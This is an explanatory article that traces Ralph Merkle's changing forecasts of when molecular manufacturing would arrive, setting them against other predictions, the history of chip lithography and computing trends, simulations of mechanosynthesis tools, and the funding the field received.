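# Ralph Merkle's forecasts of when molecular manufacturing would arrive, and how they turned out

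## What did Merkle predict, and for when?

Ralph Merkle is an American computer scientist and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Since the late 1980s he has also worked on molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to make products by placing each molecule or atom where the design specifies, under programmed control. Nobody has built a system that can do this. People have been asking Merkle for more than thirty years when somebody will, and his answers have ranged from "I don't know" to a specific year given on a slide.

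In *Nanotech*, the science writer Charles Platt (1993) described Merkle running the Computational Nanotechnology Project at Xerox PARC. Merkle was designing a robot arm of about four million atoms on a computer screen with Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had introduced the public to molecular manufacturing. He later moved to Zyvex, a company that hoped to build molecular machines. There, in the autumn of 2000, he and his colleague Robert Freitas, who designs medical nanorobots on paper, began the work that grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers. By 2010 it had 25 people at 13 institutions, according to its page *What is a Nanofactory?*. Merkle later became a professor of computing at Georgia Tech. His home page says he has been on the board of Alcor since 1998. Alcor practises cryonics, which means storing people at the temperature of liquid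 nitrogen in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Merkle made several of his remarks about timing when discussing cryonics.

### What the forecasts are about

Chemists ordinarily mix molecules and let them collide until the right ends meet. In Merkle's proposal, a machine holds the reacting parts and brings them together at a chosen spot, a process called mechanosynthesis. A tool approaches the workpiece, adds or removes one or a few atoms, withdraws, reloads and returns. The material he prefers is diamondoid, meaning diamond and similarly stiff, densely bonded solids. He described the steps in *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (MIT Technology Review, 1997). Hydrogen atoms normally cover a diamond surface and keep it from reacting. One tool would pull off two neighbouring hydrogens, and a second would bring a pair of bonded carbon atoms to the bare spot, where they would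 bond to the surface. Repeating this according to a plan would build up a shape. The tool's arm must be stiff because heat makes everything at this scale jiggle, and a floppy arm could not keep its tip on target.

An assembler is a proposed programmable molecular machine that could build many products, including copies of itself. It would be cheap because it could copy itself. Merkle compares it to the potato, a very intricate piece of molecular machinery that costs less than a dollar a pound because potatoes make more potatoes. A nanofactory would serve the same purpose as a desktop-size system in which very many molecular machines work in parallel to build large products. Zyvex Labs' *Molecular Nanotechnology*, an undated company paper, credits Merkle with a layout in which tiny stations make tiny parts and pass them to bigger stations, which join them and pass them on, so that about thirty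 stages cover the range from a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) to a metre.

Merkle's forecasts depended on building molecules far more reliably and quickly than was possible at the time. He estimated in 1997 that an assembler for diamondoid would contain hundreds of millions or billions of atoms with none out of place, so its tools would have to fail less than once in a billion operations. Chemists call a synthesis very good if it fails once in a hundred. To copy itself in about a day, the assembler would also have to finish each operation in a fraction of a millisecond. The scanning probe microscopes of the time, which scan a surface with a sharp tip and can push atoms around on it, took hours to arrange a few atoms.

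A first crude assembler and an industry that makes diamond aircraft are therefore very different achievements, probably many years apart. Merkle did not always say which one his dates referred to, which is much of the reason his forecasts are hard to interpret.

### The statements in order

The earliest forecast has the most distant date. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), Merkle writes of conveying patients to medical facilities of the "late 21st or 22nd century". He is referring to medicine that can repair frozen tissue, which is among the hardest jobs anyone has proposed for molecular machines. Because he was defending cryonics, he also had good reason to choose a late, safe date, since tissue in liquid nitrogen hardly changes and the patient can wait. The date therefore doesn't show when a first assembler would run.

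A year later, Merkle's estimate was much shorter. In Platt's paraphrase, he thought that "real results" could come in maybe twenty years if people made the right decisions. That would be about 2013. Platt does not record what would count as a real result or which decisions Merkle had in mind.

The 1997 article is the most important item in the record, and it is easy to misread because it contains three answers to the question of timing. Early on, Merkle describes molecular computers, materials fifty times as strong as steel for their weight, and surgical tools small enough to work on single cells. He writes that the ability to make such products "probably lies a few decades away". This is his own prediction, and it covers 2017 to 2037 if "a few" means two to four. Near the end, he says that people often ask him how long it will take, and that the scientifically correct answer is "I don't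 know". He then offers what he calls one perspective, arguing that if the computing trends of the previous fifty years are to continue, hardware will need molecular manufacturing "by about 2010 or 2020".

Taken strictly, that last sentence states a requirement rather than a prediction. But Merkle gave the dates in reply to a question about when, so they probably have some bearing on what he expected, and the later one falls near the early end of "a few decades". He immediately qualified them, calling the extrapolation of trends "philosophically debatable" and noting that no law of nature prevented the schedule from slipping. In his view, the worst thing about such trends was that they suggest the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. He thought systematic work would bring it sooner and neglect would make it take much longer.

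In June 1999 Merkle was one of four witnesses who testified before a House subcommittee. According to the American Institute of Physics report *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999), he compared developing the technology to developing nuclear weapons or lunar rockets. He called government funding essential because few companies could commit the "years to decades" it would need. Scoring that range as a forecast would be a mistake, because it rules out almost nothing and he was using it to argue for public funding.

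Freitas and Merkle (2004) give a narrower estimate in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They consider one to two decades a plausible time for developing an assembler, including the design and construction of early prototypes. They report that most estimates run from one to four decades and that a minority of knowledgeable observers expect it to take longer. Of all the forecasts, this one is clearest about what would be built, a prototype assembler, and it doesn't mention cheap products or medicine. It is less clear about the starting date, because they describe how long development might take without saying that it had begun. Counting from publication gives 2014 to 2024, but there is no calendar date if the period starts with the launch of a serious project. They add that good published designs could shorten the period significantly, and they warn against confusing "mere glimpses of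 the summit" with being close to it.

Merkle wrote *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology*, an undated essay, during his Georgia Tech years, more than a decade after Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). In it he asks how long the technology will take and answers "We don't know". He gives no number, but adds that the sooner work begins, the sooner the benefits will come.

Merkle gave three estimates in *Science, Technology, and Exaltation* (2015), a keynote to the Mormon Transhumanist Association. He first said of the ability to arrange atoms at will, "Another 20 years, something like that, 25 years, we'll have this," which means 2035 to 2040. Later he showed a graph of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that turns downward on the assumption that molecular manufacturing arrives around 2030 and people begin planting "diamond trees", devices that would take the gas out of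 the air. In closing, he said that trends suggest 15 to 20 years, or 2030 to 2035, but immediately called this a bit of an error because the time depends on what people do.

An audience member asked Merkle how confident he was, suggesting 30 percent as an example of the kind of answer wanted, but he gave no percentage. He was sure that the technology would come at some point, and he thought it could come on the time scale of his talk if people put in the effort. He found it harder to say whether it would, because nobody had yet funded a focused project, and without one he could not make a strong statement about dates. The time scale in his talk sounds like a prediction, but his answers made it conditional on that effort.

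Two more statements are undated. On his home page, which he has updated since mid-2022, Merkle writes of the medical advances "we can expect in the next few decades" and of the few decades that cryonics patients still have to wait. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which he co-founded, suggests that "perhaps by the 2020s" molecular manufacturing may enable the construction of complex medical nanorobots, such as an artificial white blood cell that would digest bacteria. People often attribute this tentative statement to Merkle himself, but it is the group's.

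In the table, the years in brackets count from the date of the statement.

| Year | Source | What would arrive | When | Kind of statement and condition | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | *The technical feasibility of cryonics* | Medicine able to treat frozen patients | Late 21st or 22nd century | Assumption | Merkle |
| 1993 | Platt | "Real results" | Maybe twenty years (2013) | Conditional forecast: the right decisions | Merkle, in paraphrase |
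| 1997 | MIT Technology Review | Products with every atom in place | "Probably" a few decades | Prediction; sooner with systematic work | Merkle |
| 1997 | MIT Technology Review | Molecular manufacturing | By about 2010 or 2020 | Requirement: if computer hardware is to stay on trend | Merkle |
| 1999 | AIP | Nanotechnology's potential | Years to decades | Argument for public funding | Merkle, in paraphrase |
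| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | An assembler, early prototypes included | One to two decades (2014–2024) | Prediction of a development time; shorter with good designs | Joint |
| After 2002 | Merkle, essay | Molecular manufacturing | "We don't know" | No forecast | Merkle |
| 2015 | Merkle, keynote | Molecular manufacturing | 15 to 25 years (2030–2040) | Prediction from trends; in discussion, conditional on a funded, focused project | Merkle |
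| Undated | Nanofactory Collaboration | Complex medical nanorobots | "Perhaps by the 2020s" | Prediction, doubly hedged | The group |
| Undated | Merkle, home page | Mature nanomedicine | Next few decades | Prediction | Merkle |

### What others expected

Other enthusiasts gave similar estimates and were just as reluctant to give them. Drexler and his co-authors discussed timing in a popular 1991 book, in a chapter that the Foresight Institute has online as *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*. They wrote that "No one knows" when molecular manufacturing will arrive, and that although one can calculate how a molecular machine would behave, one can only guess at a timetable.

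In *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, Chris Phoenix (2002) said that a sensible timeline was impossible, but concluded that a self-copying manufacturing system with a wide range of products was possible in under ten years, likely in fifteen and almost certain within thirty. Counted from July 2002, those periods end in 2012, 2017 and 2032. Phoenix is more open than Merkle about where his figures come from. The shortest assumes that a government would spend a few billion dollars on a project with perhaps 10,000 or more researchers, who would work on many solutions at once and start from Merkle's design for a simple hydrocarbon assembler. Such a project might need only five to eight years. Phoenix admits that the fifteen-year figure is a guess, which allows ten years for the necessary techniques to mature and five more before a company could make the business case. He also gives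 three dates with increasing confidence, whereas Merkle in 1997 gave one loose range, qualified with "probably".

Zyvex was bolder in its company paper, calling molecular nanotechnology "almost certain" to arrive within twenty years, and possibly much sooner with directed research. Merkle had worked at Zyvex but did not sign this forecast. A company with an assembler to sell also has an interest in predicting an early date.

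The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, testified alongside Merkle in 1999 and estimated that developing a product would take perhaps 10 or 20 years. The figure is similar to Merkle's, but the product need not have been anything like an assembler. Pescovitz had asked Smalley in a November 1997 newspaper interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, how long it would be until molecular nanotechnology took off, and Smalley saw "no sensible way of telling right now". He also argued that a robot hand could not build with atoms by itself, because its fingers would be too fat and the atoms would stick to them, though he thought it could be done with a catalyst or enzyme at the fingertip.

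The same care applies to *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), in which the inventor and futurist told Congress that most technology would be "nanotechnology" by the 2020s. He was extrapolating the rate at which devices shrink, and devices can shrink a great deal without anyone building an assembler. Mihail Roco, a senior adviser at the US National Science Foundation and a key architect of the government's nanotechnology programme, came closer to Merkle's subject in 2006. In remarks that the Nanofactory Collaboration reproduces, he expected molecular devices to work together in networks after 2015 to 2020, and thought artificial organs or nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years (2016 to 2036).

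## Why did he name 2010 to 2020, and did computers need molecular manufacturing by then?

Merkle based the dates 2010 and 2020 on the history of computer hardware. In his 1997 article in MIT Technology Review, he wrote that logic elements, the switches a computer calculates with, had been getting smaller, cheaper and faster for fifty years. The trend had continued as engineers moved from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. He thought the limits of lithography would force engineers to change technology again.

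Manufacturers make chips by lithography. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, develop the film, and repeat with other patterns until the circuit is complete. Merkle compared this to building a car by throwing tools at it from more than a mile away. Designs already existed for logic elements of fewer than 1,000 atoms, and at that size every atom has to be in the right place. He did not believe that light or sprayed chemicals could place atoms that precisely. So if hardware was to keep improving at the same pace, manufacturers would need a way to place atoms according to a plan. Extending the trend gives a rough date for when they would need it.

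Merkle (1998), in *Making smaller, faster, cheaper computers*, based his forecast on two principles: scanning probe microscopes could already move single atoms, and self-replication could make things cheaply in enormous quantities. A process that placed atoms perfectly but slowly would not have continued the trend in computers, because cost matters as much as size. A computer needs a vast number of switches, and each has to cost almost nothing.

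Some people in the chip industry accepted much of this. Thomas Theis of IBM's research laboratory wrote in *Nanotechnology and the future of information technology* that conventional optical lithography would not reach the atomic scale. But he described a mixture of methods rather than an assembler. He expected scanning probes and other new kinds of lithography, combined with better chemistry, to give control over structure at every scale "over the next few decades", and thought this would keep the cost of computing falling exponentially.

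### The trend in heat

Merkle gave no chart or table to support the dates in his magazine article. He had made a related extrapolation about energy four years earlier, in *Reversible electronic logic using switches* (Merkle, 1993). He argued that packing switches more densely produces more heat, which will eventually limit their density unless each operation uses much less energy.

Ordinary logic erases information, and erasing one bit must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Merkle put this limit at almost 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature in the long version of his cryonics paper (Cryonics, 1994). Reversible logic avoids the limit by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, so it erases nothing. In 1993, Merkle estimated that the limit would become significant "within one to two decades", or between 2003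 and 2013.

Eleven years later, the same kind of extrapolation gave much later dates. Frank (2004), in *Reversible Computing*, used the industry's own roadmaps and found transistors still about 10,000 times above the floor and perhaps 15 to 30 years from reaching it (2019 to 2034). The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because "significant" is a looser standard than "reached". Frank also identified a nearer limit, at about 100 kT, below which ordinary switches become unreliable. Later roadmaps had the energy levelling off at around 2 electronvolts, close to that limit and about a hundred times the floor. Ordinary transistors were therefore likely to stop improving well before the point Merkle had in mind, and extending their past performance in a straight line didn't show this.

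### How the date depends on the assumptions

The size trend is easy to write down. Suppose the smallest feature on a chip is L₀ wide in year t₀, and each new generation of chips, arriving every g years, shrinks it to 0.7 of its previous width. (This halves the area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, so twice as many transistors fit.) The feature reaches a target width L in the year

t = t₀ + g × ln(L₀ / L) / ln(1 / 0.7)

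This calculation is an illustration, not Merkle's own. Leading chips in 1997 had features of about 250 nanometres. Silicon has about 50 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a cube of 1,000 atoms is about 2.7 nanometres on a side. Shrinking features from 250 to 2.7 nanometres takes 12.7 generations. Chips would reach that size in 2022 if a generation lasts two years, or in 2035 if it lasts three.

| Target width | Silicon atoms in a cube of that width | Two-year generations | Three-year generations |
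|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 50,000 | 2015 | 2024 |
| 2.7 nm | 1,000 | 2022 | 2035 |
| 0.27 nm | 1 | 2035 | 2054 |

Changing either assumption can move the date by a decade or more. *How Will the Information Technology Revolution Be Extended?*, a 2007 chapter from the US National Academies, used much the same trend as Merkle but with the single atom as its target. It estimated that reaching this target would take 20 to 30 years, which gives 2027 to 2037, later than Merkle's range.

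To reach 1,000 atoms by 2020, chipmakers would have needed a new generation every 1.8 years, only a little faster than the industry's pace at the time. To reach it by 2010, they would have needed one every year. The earlier date makes more sense if Merkle thought lithography would fail long before features got that small. He probably did, because he wrote in the same article that chipmakers would have to move beyond lithography "in a decade or so", or around 2007. With two-year generations, features in 2010 would have been about 25 nanometres wide.

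The example also favours the early dates, because it tracks the width of a single line and a logic element takes up more room than that. A chip with lines 2.7 nanometres wide would still use far more than 1,000 atoms for each logic element.

### Needing it and having it

Even a perfect calculation of this kind only shows when computer makers would want molecular manufacturing, not that anyone would have it by then. Merkle made this point when he called such extrapolation debatable and warned against believing in an ordained schedule.

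In 2012, within Merkle's range of dates, IBM researchers stored one bit of computer memory in 12 iron atoms and a byte in 96, as R&D World's *Determining the Atomic Limits of Magnetic Memory* reported. Disk drives of the time used about a million atoms per bit. A storage element of roughly the size the trend called for therefore existed, but nobody could have made a trillion of them. The researchers had built it at a temperature close to absolute zero with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which images and alters a surface atom by atom.

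The argument's weakest step is probably the one from "some new technology" to "molecular manufacturing". *Physical Limits of Computing* traces the long trend back through transistors, tubes and relays to gears, citing Kurzweil's work of 1999, and adds that the doubling seems to have sped up. But someone who had only this curve in 1940 could not have predicted the transistor. The curve fits equally well with a better version of the existing technology, or with several partial replacements.

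Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a special case of the learning curve, in which the cost of a switch falls steadily as the total number ever made rises. On this view, the cost falls over time only because factories keep producing more switches. This fits Merkle's belief that when molecular manufacturing arrives depends on what people do, but it makes the trend less useful for predicting the date, because nobody has made any products that way and there is no learning curve to extend.

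Merkle didn't always follow his own warning. When people asked about timing in 2010, he pointed them to Kurzweil's trend curves for the best estimates, and he appealed to trends again in his 2015 keynote before qualifying the answer. Kurzweil's best-known chart runs from the machines that processed the 1890 American census to modern chips, and Kurzweil takes it as a sign that a new technology takes over whenever an old one runs out. This is very close to the ordained schedule that Merkle had warned about. The curves can be squared with his warning if they are read as a record of what sustained effort usually achieves, but then they apply only to fields where people are making that effort.

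### What chipmakers did instead

Chipmakers never moved beyond lithography. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, began volume production of its "2 nm" generation in late 2025, and it still prints the patterns with light.

Merkle underestimated how fine a pattern light could print. The narrowest line in a dense, repeating pattern is about k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ is a factor that cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With 193-nanometre light and water between the lens and the wafer (NA = 1.35), this gives about 36 nanometres. Chipmakers went below that by splitting one pattern over several exposures. From 2019 they also used extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, in volume production. This lowers the single-exposure limit to about 10 nanometres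 at the usual NA of 0.33.

An isolated line can be much narrower than the lines in a dense pattern. Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, showed a transistor gate only 9 nanometres wide that the laboratory had made in 2001 with 248-nanometre light. Keast thought engineers could probably print the features they would need, but asked whether the devices would work. Making them work turned out to be harder than printing them, because current leaks through a very short transistor even when it is off. To reduce the leakage, engineers changed the transistor's shape, first raising the channel into a fin with the gate on three sides, and then dividing it into thin sheets with the gate all the way round.

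The name "2 nm" is misleading, because it doesn't refer to the width of anything on the chip. For chips of that generation, the 2021 edition of the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projected gates about 14 nanometres long and 45 nanometres apart, with the finest wires 20 nanometres apart (both spacings measured centre to centre). A sheet of the channel 14 nanometres long, 20 wide and 5 thick would contain about 70,000 silicon atoms, and a transistor has several sheets. So although the names of chip generations kept remarkably close to the two-year line in the table, the transistors themselves are still far larger than logic elements of 1,000 atoms.

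Merkle was closer to right about the need for atomic precision, at least in one dimension. Chipmakers now deposit some films one atomic layer at a time, which lets them control thickness almost to the atom. They use gases that react with the whole surface and then stop, a refined form of the spraying he had dismissed. They still don't choose where each atom goes within the layer.

Silicon chips could also improve further than his argument implied. SpaceNews reported an analysis by James Meindl of Georgia Tech, who concluded that transistors could shrink by another factor of ten and that a chip could hold more than a trillion of them. At the time, chips with a billion transistors were about to go into production. The American company Cerebras has since passed a trillion by using an entire wafer as one chip, and its 2024 model has four trillion. Other companies stack memory cells in hundreds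 of layers or join several chips in one package.

### Did computers stay on schedule?

Merkle's claim was conditional, so it matters whether hardware kept improving at the old pace. In his article, he described a billion billion instructions per second as a billion times what a desktop computer could do, which puts a 1997 desktop at about a billion per second. If speed doubled every 18 months, a desktop in 2020 would be about 40,000 times as fast, at 4 × 10¹³ instructions per second.

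Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics card that went on sale in September 2020, has a peak of about 3.6 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second. That is almost exactly on schedule, and Nvidia's chip was made with lithography. But the card reaches that speed by doing thousands of simple calculations at once. A single processor core, following one list of instructions, had improved by a factor of tens rather than tens of thousands, because clock speeds stopped rising much in the mid-2000s when chips became too hot. Merkle was right in 1993 that heat would be a serious limit, though it became one long before transistors got near the floor he was writing about.

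So computers did not need molecular manufacturing by 2020 for work that can be split into many parallel pieces. They fell behind the trend on other work, and no new manufacturing technology closed the gap. Neither outcome supports the idea that the trend would lead to molecular manufacturing.

Merkle wrote that nanotechnology should make it possible to fit a billion billion instructions per second into a computer the size of a sugar cube, and such a machine is still a very long way off. He did not promise it by 2020, and the trend would not have produced it by then, because a billionfold gain takes 30 doublings, which at 18 months each would take 45 years, until 2042. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed a billion billion operations per second in 2022. It fills 74 cabinets and drew about 21 megawatts in that test, enough for a small town. The test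 counts arithmetic on high-precision numbers, which is not quite the same as counting instructions. Nvidia has since matched that number of operations per second in one rack using well over 100 kilowatts, but only with four-bit numbers, which are precise enough for running neural networks but far too coarse for most scientific work.

To close this gap, Merkle's small computer would need a different way of computing as well as a different way of manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories estimated in undated slides how much power a machine a thousand times faster than Frontier would need. Scaled down to Frontier's speed, the figures are more than 10 megawatts with the technology of the time, more than 1 megawatt in 2030, and more than 1 kilowatt if switches ran close to thermal noise. A kilowatt is the output of a small electric heater, and a computer the size of a sugar cube would need extraordinary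 cooling if it gave off that much heat. Merkle proposed using reversible logic, which avoids erasing information. In the Cryonics paper he assumed 10⁻²² joules per logic operation and calculated that, at room temperature, fewer than one operation in thirty could then erase information.

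## Could earlier design, computer modelling and more money bring it sooner?

In MIT Technology Review, Merkle warned readers not to trust in a predetermined schedule, and added that a lot depends on when the work starts. He wanted engineers to design molecular machines before anyone could build them, and to test the designs on computers. He also wanted a large, coordinated project, like those behind the atomic bomb and the Moon landing.

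### Designing a machine nobody can build yet

Freitas and Merkle argued in 2004 that nobody is likely to build an assembler without a design for one. Even a design far beyond what present tools can build is useful, because engineers can work backwards from it. They ask what machine could build the assembler, then what simpler machine could build that one, until they reach something a laboratory can make today. Drexler called this backward chaining. He contrasted it with the usual way of doing science, in which researchers take whatever next step looks interesting and likely to attract funding. That adds steadily to knowledge but needn't lead to any particular machine.

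Merkle compared the process to climbing a tall mountain with base camps. The right places for the camps depend on where the summit is, so the climbers have to study the summit first. He thought of one of his own designs as the last camp, close enough to the summit that the final climb would clearly succeed, but much easier to reach.

The first step is harder to work out backwards from the goal. The obvious tool for building a molecular robot arm is another molecular robot arm, so the first one has to be made some other way. In 1997 Merkle suggested using an improved scanning microscope, or a simpler arm that would assemble itself from molecules. He also suggested leaving diamond until later and building the early machines from large molecular blocks of tens to thousands of atoms each. These would need fewer assembly steps, tolerate more mistakes and work without a vacuum. The Nanofactory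 Collaboration later preferred to go straight to diamond and called the other approaches circuitous. Both plans were worked out from the same goal, so knowing the goal didn't settle what to do first.

By 2004 there was less design work than the argument required. Freitas and Merkle complained that Drexler's *Nanosystems* gave several workable solutions to every problem but never picked one, and that nobody had since produced a complete design. They imagined people building a flying machine without a common plan, with one designing helicopter blades, another designing wings, and a third working on throwing lit dynamite out of the back. They thought a dozen well-coordinated people could start to produce coherent designs, though a complete one would take a team some years.

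Freitas and Merkle published their own plan for reaching a nanofactory in 2025, through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small Californian organisation where both have been senior fellows. The Collaboration calls it the first known attempt to describe an experimental path all the way to a working nanofactory. Freitas and Merkle (2006) date the plan 2008/2025 in *Nanofactory Roadmap*, a web page they have since updated. They apparently wrote it in 2008 and held it back for 17 years. Two companion reports by Freitas, on the equipment and tips for a molecular workstation, have similar double dates. The delay fits poorly with their claim in 2004 that development would go faster if designs were widely available. A start-up was pursuing the same approach in secret during those years, which may explain it.

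### Testing it in a computer

Merkle pointed out that Boeing could design an aircraft on a computer and simulate building and flying it before making a real one. He thought molecular engineers could do the same and quickly discard most of the bad ideas. His 1997 article proposed four molecular tools for building with carbon and hydrogen alone. Using only two elements made the reactions easier to analyse and still allowed struts, bearings, gears and robot arms.

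| Tool | What it would do | Proposed working end |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen abstraction | Pull a hydrogen atom off the surface, leaving a reactive site | Two triple-bonded carbon atoms, the outer one with a free bond |
| Dimer deposition | Add two carbon atoms at reactive sites | A carbon dimer with an oxygen atom on each side |
| Carbene insertion | Add carbon almost anywhere on the workpiece | A carbon atom with two free bonds |
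| Hydrogen deposition | Cover a reactive site with hydrogen, making it inert | A hydrogen atom with a weak bond to tin |

Later modelling tested these ideas and changed some of them. A team that included Freitas and Merkle studied a dimer tool in which germanium replaced oxygen. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the team used more than 100,000 hours of processor time, or over eleven years on a single processor. In the simulation, the tool placed its two carbon atoms on a diamond surface of 200 atoms, both at room temperature and at 80 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

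Freitas and Merkle then spent three years designing a full set of tools, which they finished in 2007 and published in 2008. It has nine tooltips and 65 reaction sequences for making diamond, graphene and carbon nanotubes. The sequences also cover recharging the tools and making new ones, so in theory the set could replace itself once the first tools had been made by other means. For each step, they calculated the intended reaction and the unwanted ones they considered plausible.

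Calculations of this kind had already failed to convince the National Research Council committee that reviewed the federal nanotechnology programme at Congress's request. In its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee accepted that the technical arguments for molecular manufacturing drew on established science, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or energy efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems would eventually reach. It wrote that showing a structure would be stable does not tell anyone how to build it, and that the arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators. The comparison could be read as encouraging or discouraging, because rockets did reach space but nobody has built a space elevator.

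A rough calculation, which is not the committee's, shows why error rates are hard to predict. If the energy barrier to the wrong reaction is higher than the barrier to the right one by ΔE, heat will cause the wrong reaction in about e^(−ΔE/kT) of attempts, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. To get the error rate of one in a billion that Merkle wanted, ΔE must be about 0.54 electronvolts at room temperature. The quantum-chemistry methods that are fast enough for this work are often off by 0.1 electronvolts or more, and at room temperature a mistake of that size changes the predicted error rate about fiftyfold. Cooling to 80 kelvin reduces the necessary difference to 0.14 electronvolts, which makes it easier to leave a safe margin. But the formula covers only errors due to heat, and can't predict how often a surface will be dirty or a tool will attach at the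 wrong angle.

The Boeing comparison has the same weakness. Boeing could trust its simulations because it had decades of flights and wind-tunnel tests to check them against, but in 2006 nobody had made or used any of Merkle's tools.

The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory. The Collaboration took this as support for its plans. According to notes of his conversation with the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014), Drexler said the recommendation was missing from the executive summary and got little attention.

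Later experiments have partly supported the modelling. In 1991, Merkle and his colleagues published a theoretical study of a hydrogen abstraction tool. In a 2025 experiment, a molecule with the same kind of working end, a pair of carbon atoms with a free bond, pulled chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon. Wang estimates in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that published work demonstrates or strongly implies 60 to 70 percent of the early tool requirements in one of Freitas's workstation reports. Wang was an early investor in the company that did the work, and he concedes that the results are weaker on diamond surfaces and on combining several tools in one machine.

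### Who paid, and how much

The Collaboration had very little money in its first decade. It values the time and equipment its participants donated at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or $3.8 million in all. Most of the increase came from a British public research council, which paid for experiments by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Freitas and Moriarty began discussing the idea in January 2005, but the experiments did not start until October 2008. The Collaboration said $1 million to $5 million a year would be ideal for the following five years.

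Merkle had asked Congress for government funding in 1999, and the United States started a National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) soon afterwards. The *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* puts the initiative's total budget since 2001 at more than $45 billion, including the request for 2025. That is about $1.8 billion a year, so even $5 million would have been less than 0.3 percent of it. But most of the money went to work other than molecular manufacturing. The scientist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that the vision of molecular manufacturing seemed to have inspired the programme at first, before fears of "nano-bots" and "grey goo" set in. Merkle complained in his undated essay that people were using the word "nanotechnology" for stain-resistant trousers and suntan lotion. Still, the comparison exaggerates the neglect, because some federal money paid for microscopes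 and surface science that any attempt at an assembler would need.

Substantial funding came from Canadian Bank Note, a company that prints passports and banknotes. It acquired the start-up Nanofactory Corporation in 2017, according to the chemist Damian Allis's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The start-up was already operating when Allis joined it in 2008. CBN Nano Technologies, the sister company that now does the work, also dates from 2017. In July 2019 the federal government put C$40 million towards its five-year project, which was planned to cost C$220 million, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). Global Trade Alert's *Canada* (2019) converts the government's share to US$30.2 million. At that rate the whole project would cost about US$166 million, or US$33 million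 a year, more than six times the top of the Collaboration's ideal range. These project totals are planned spending, and actual spending may have differed.

| Money | Period | Amount per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanofactory Collaboration | 2001–07 | $0.2 million | Estimated value of donated time and equipment |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | 2008–10 | $0.8 million | The same, mostly British public money |
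| Nanofactory Collaboration's ideal | Five years | $1–5 million | Request |
| CBN Nano Technologies | Five years, announced in 2019 | About US$33 million | Plan, including the government's share |
| US National Nanotechnology Initiative | 2025 | $2.2 billion | Budget request for all nanotechnology |

Canadian Bank Note wanted security features that counterfeiters could not copy. In the Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*, Gordon McKechnie, a senior vice-president, called the project "a big gamble". About 70 people were working on it then, and he thought they would show within a year or two that manufacturing with atomic accuracy was possible. The Collaboration had expected corporate and government money to follow a first demonstration of diamond mechanosynthesis, but Canadian Bank Note and the government committed themselves years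 before the company published its main results.

### The lesson of Babbage

The computer is Merkle's favourite evidence that people can delay a technology. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer, in the 1830s. Engineers already knew about relays, which are electrically operated switches, and telegraph companies soon used them widely. But nobody built a relay computer until about a century later.

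His explanation for the delay has changed. In 1997 he said that nobody had a good theory of computation. In 2004 he and Freitas blamed Babbage and everyone else for not surveying the possible designs, which would have led them to relays. In his undated essay, he wrote that people knew about the invention but ignored it because they are slow to accept new ideas. By 2010 he was blaming a lack of effort and funding. These explanations can all be partly true, but each tends to support whatever he was recommending at the time, such as more modelling or a bigger budget.

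The history fits the first explanation better than the last. Claude Shannon's thesis on designing relay circuits with algebra dates from 1937, shortly before the first relay computers. Babbage did get money, though for the Difference Engine, an earlier and simpler calculating machine. The project had a clear goal and detailed drawings, and the British government spent about £17,000 on it, a very large sum at the time, but gave up in 1842 with the machine unfinished.

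Merkle's other examples, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, succeeded. But physicists had split the uranium nucleus before the Manhattan Project began, and rockets had put people into space before President Kennedy chose the Moon as a goal. In 1997, no one had done a comparable experiment for molecular manufacturing.

### If nobody meets the condition

Merkle's 2015 forecast depended on somebody funding a focused project, so it can't be wrong if nobody did. It may still be a poor guide to when the technology will arrive, because Merkle didn't estimate how likely that funding was. "A focused project" is also so loose a condition that it is easy to say afterwards that it wasn't met, however much people have spent. His 1997 forecast of a "few decades" is easier to prove wrong, because he called it probable without first requiring such a project.

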